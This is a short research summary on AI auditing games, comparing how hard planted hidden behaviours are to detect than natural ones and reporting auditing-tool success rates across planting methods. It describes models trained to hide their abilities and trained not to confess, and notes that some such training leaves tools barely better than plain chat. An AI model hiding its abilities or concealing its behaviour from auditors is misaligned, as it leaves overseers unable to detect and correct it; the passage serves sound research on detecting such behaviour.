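It isn't clear whether the problems planted in auditing games are easier or harder to find than ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, which would make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually. But a model trained directly to hide its abilities may never write out a plan to do so, and Taylor and colleagues think this could make it harder to catch than a model that reasons its way to hiding them.

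How a behaviour is planted can affect the success rate more than which tool is used to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on examples of it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who tested a tool only on the easiest models would badly underestimate how much it misses on the hardest.
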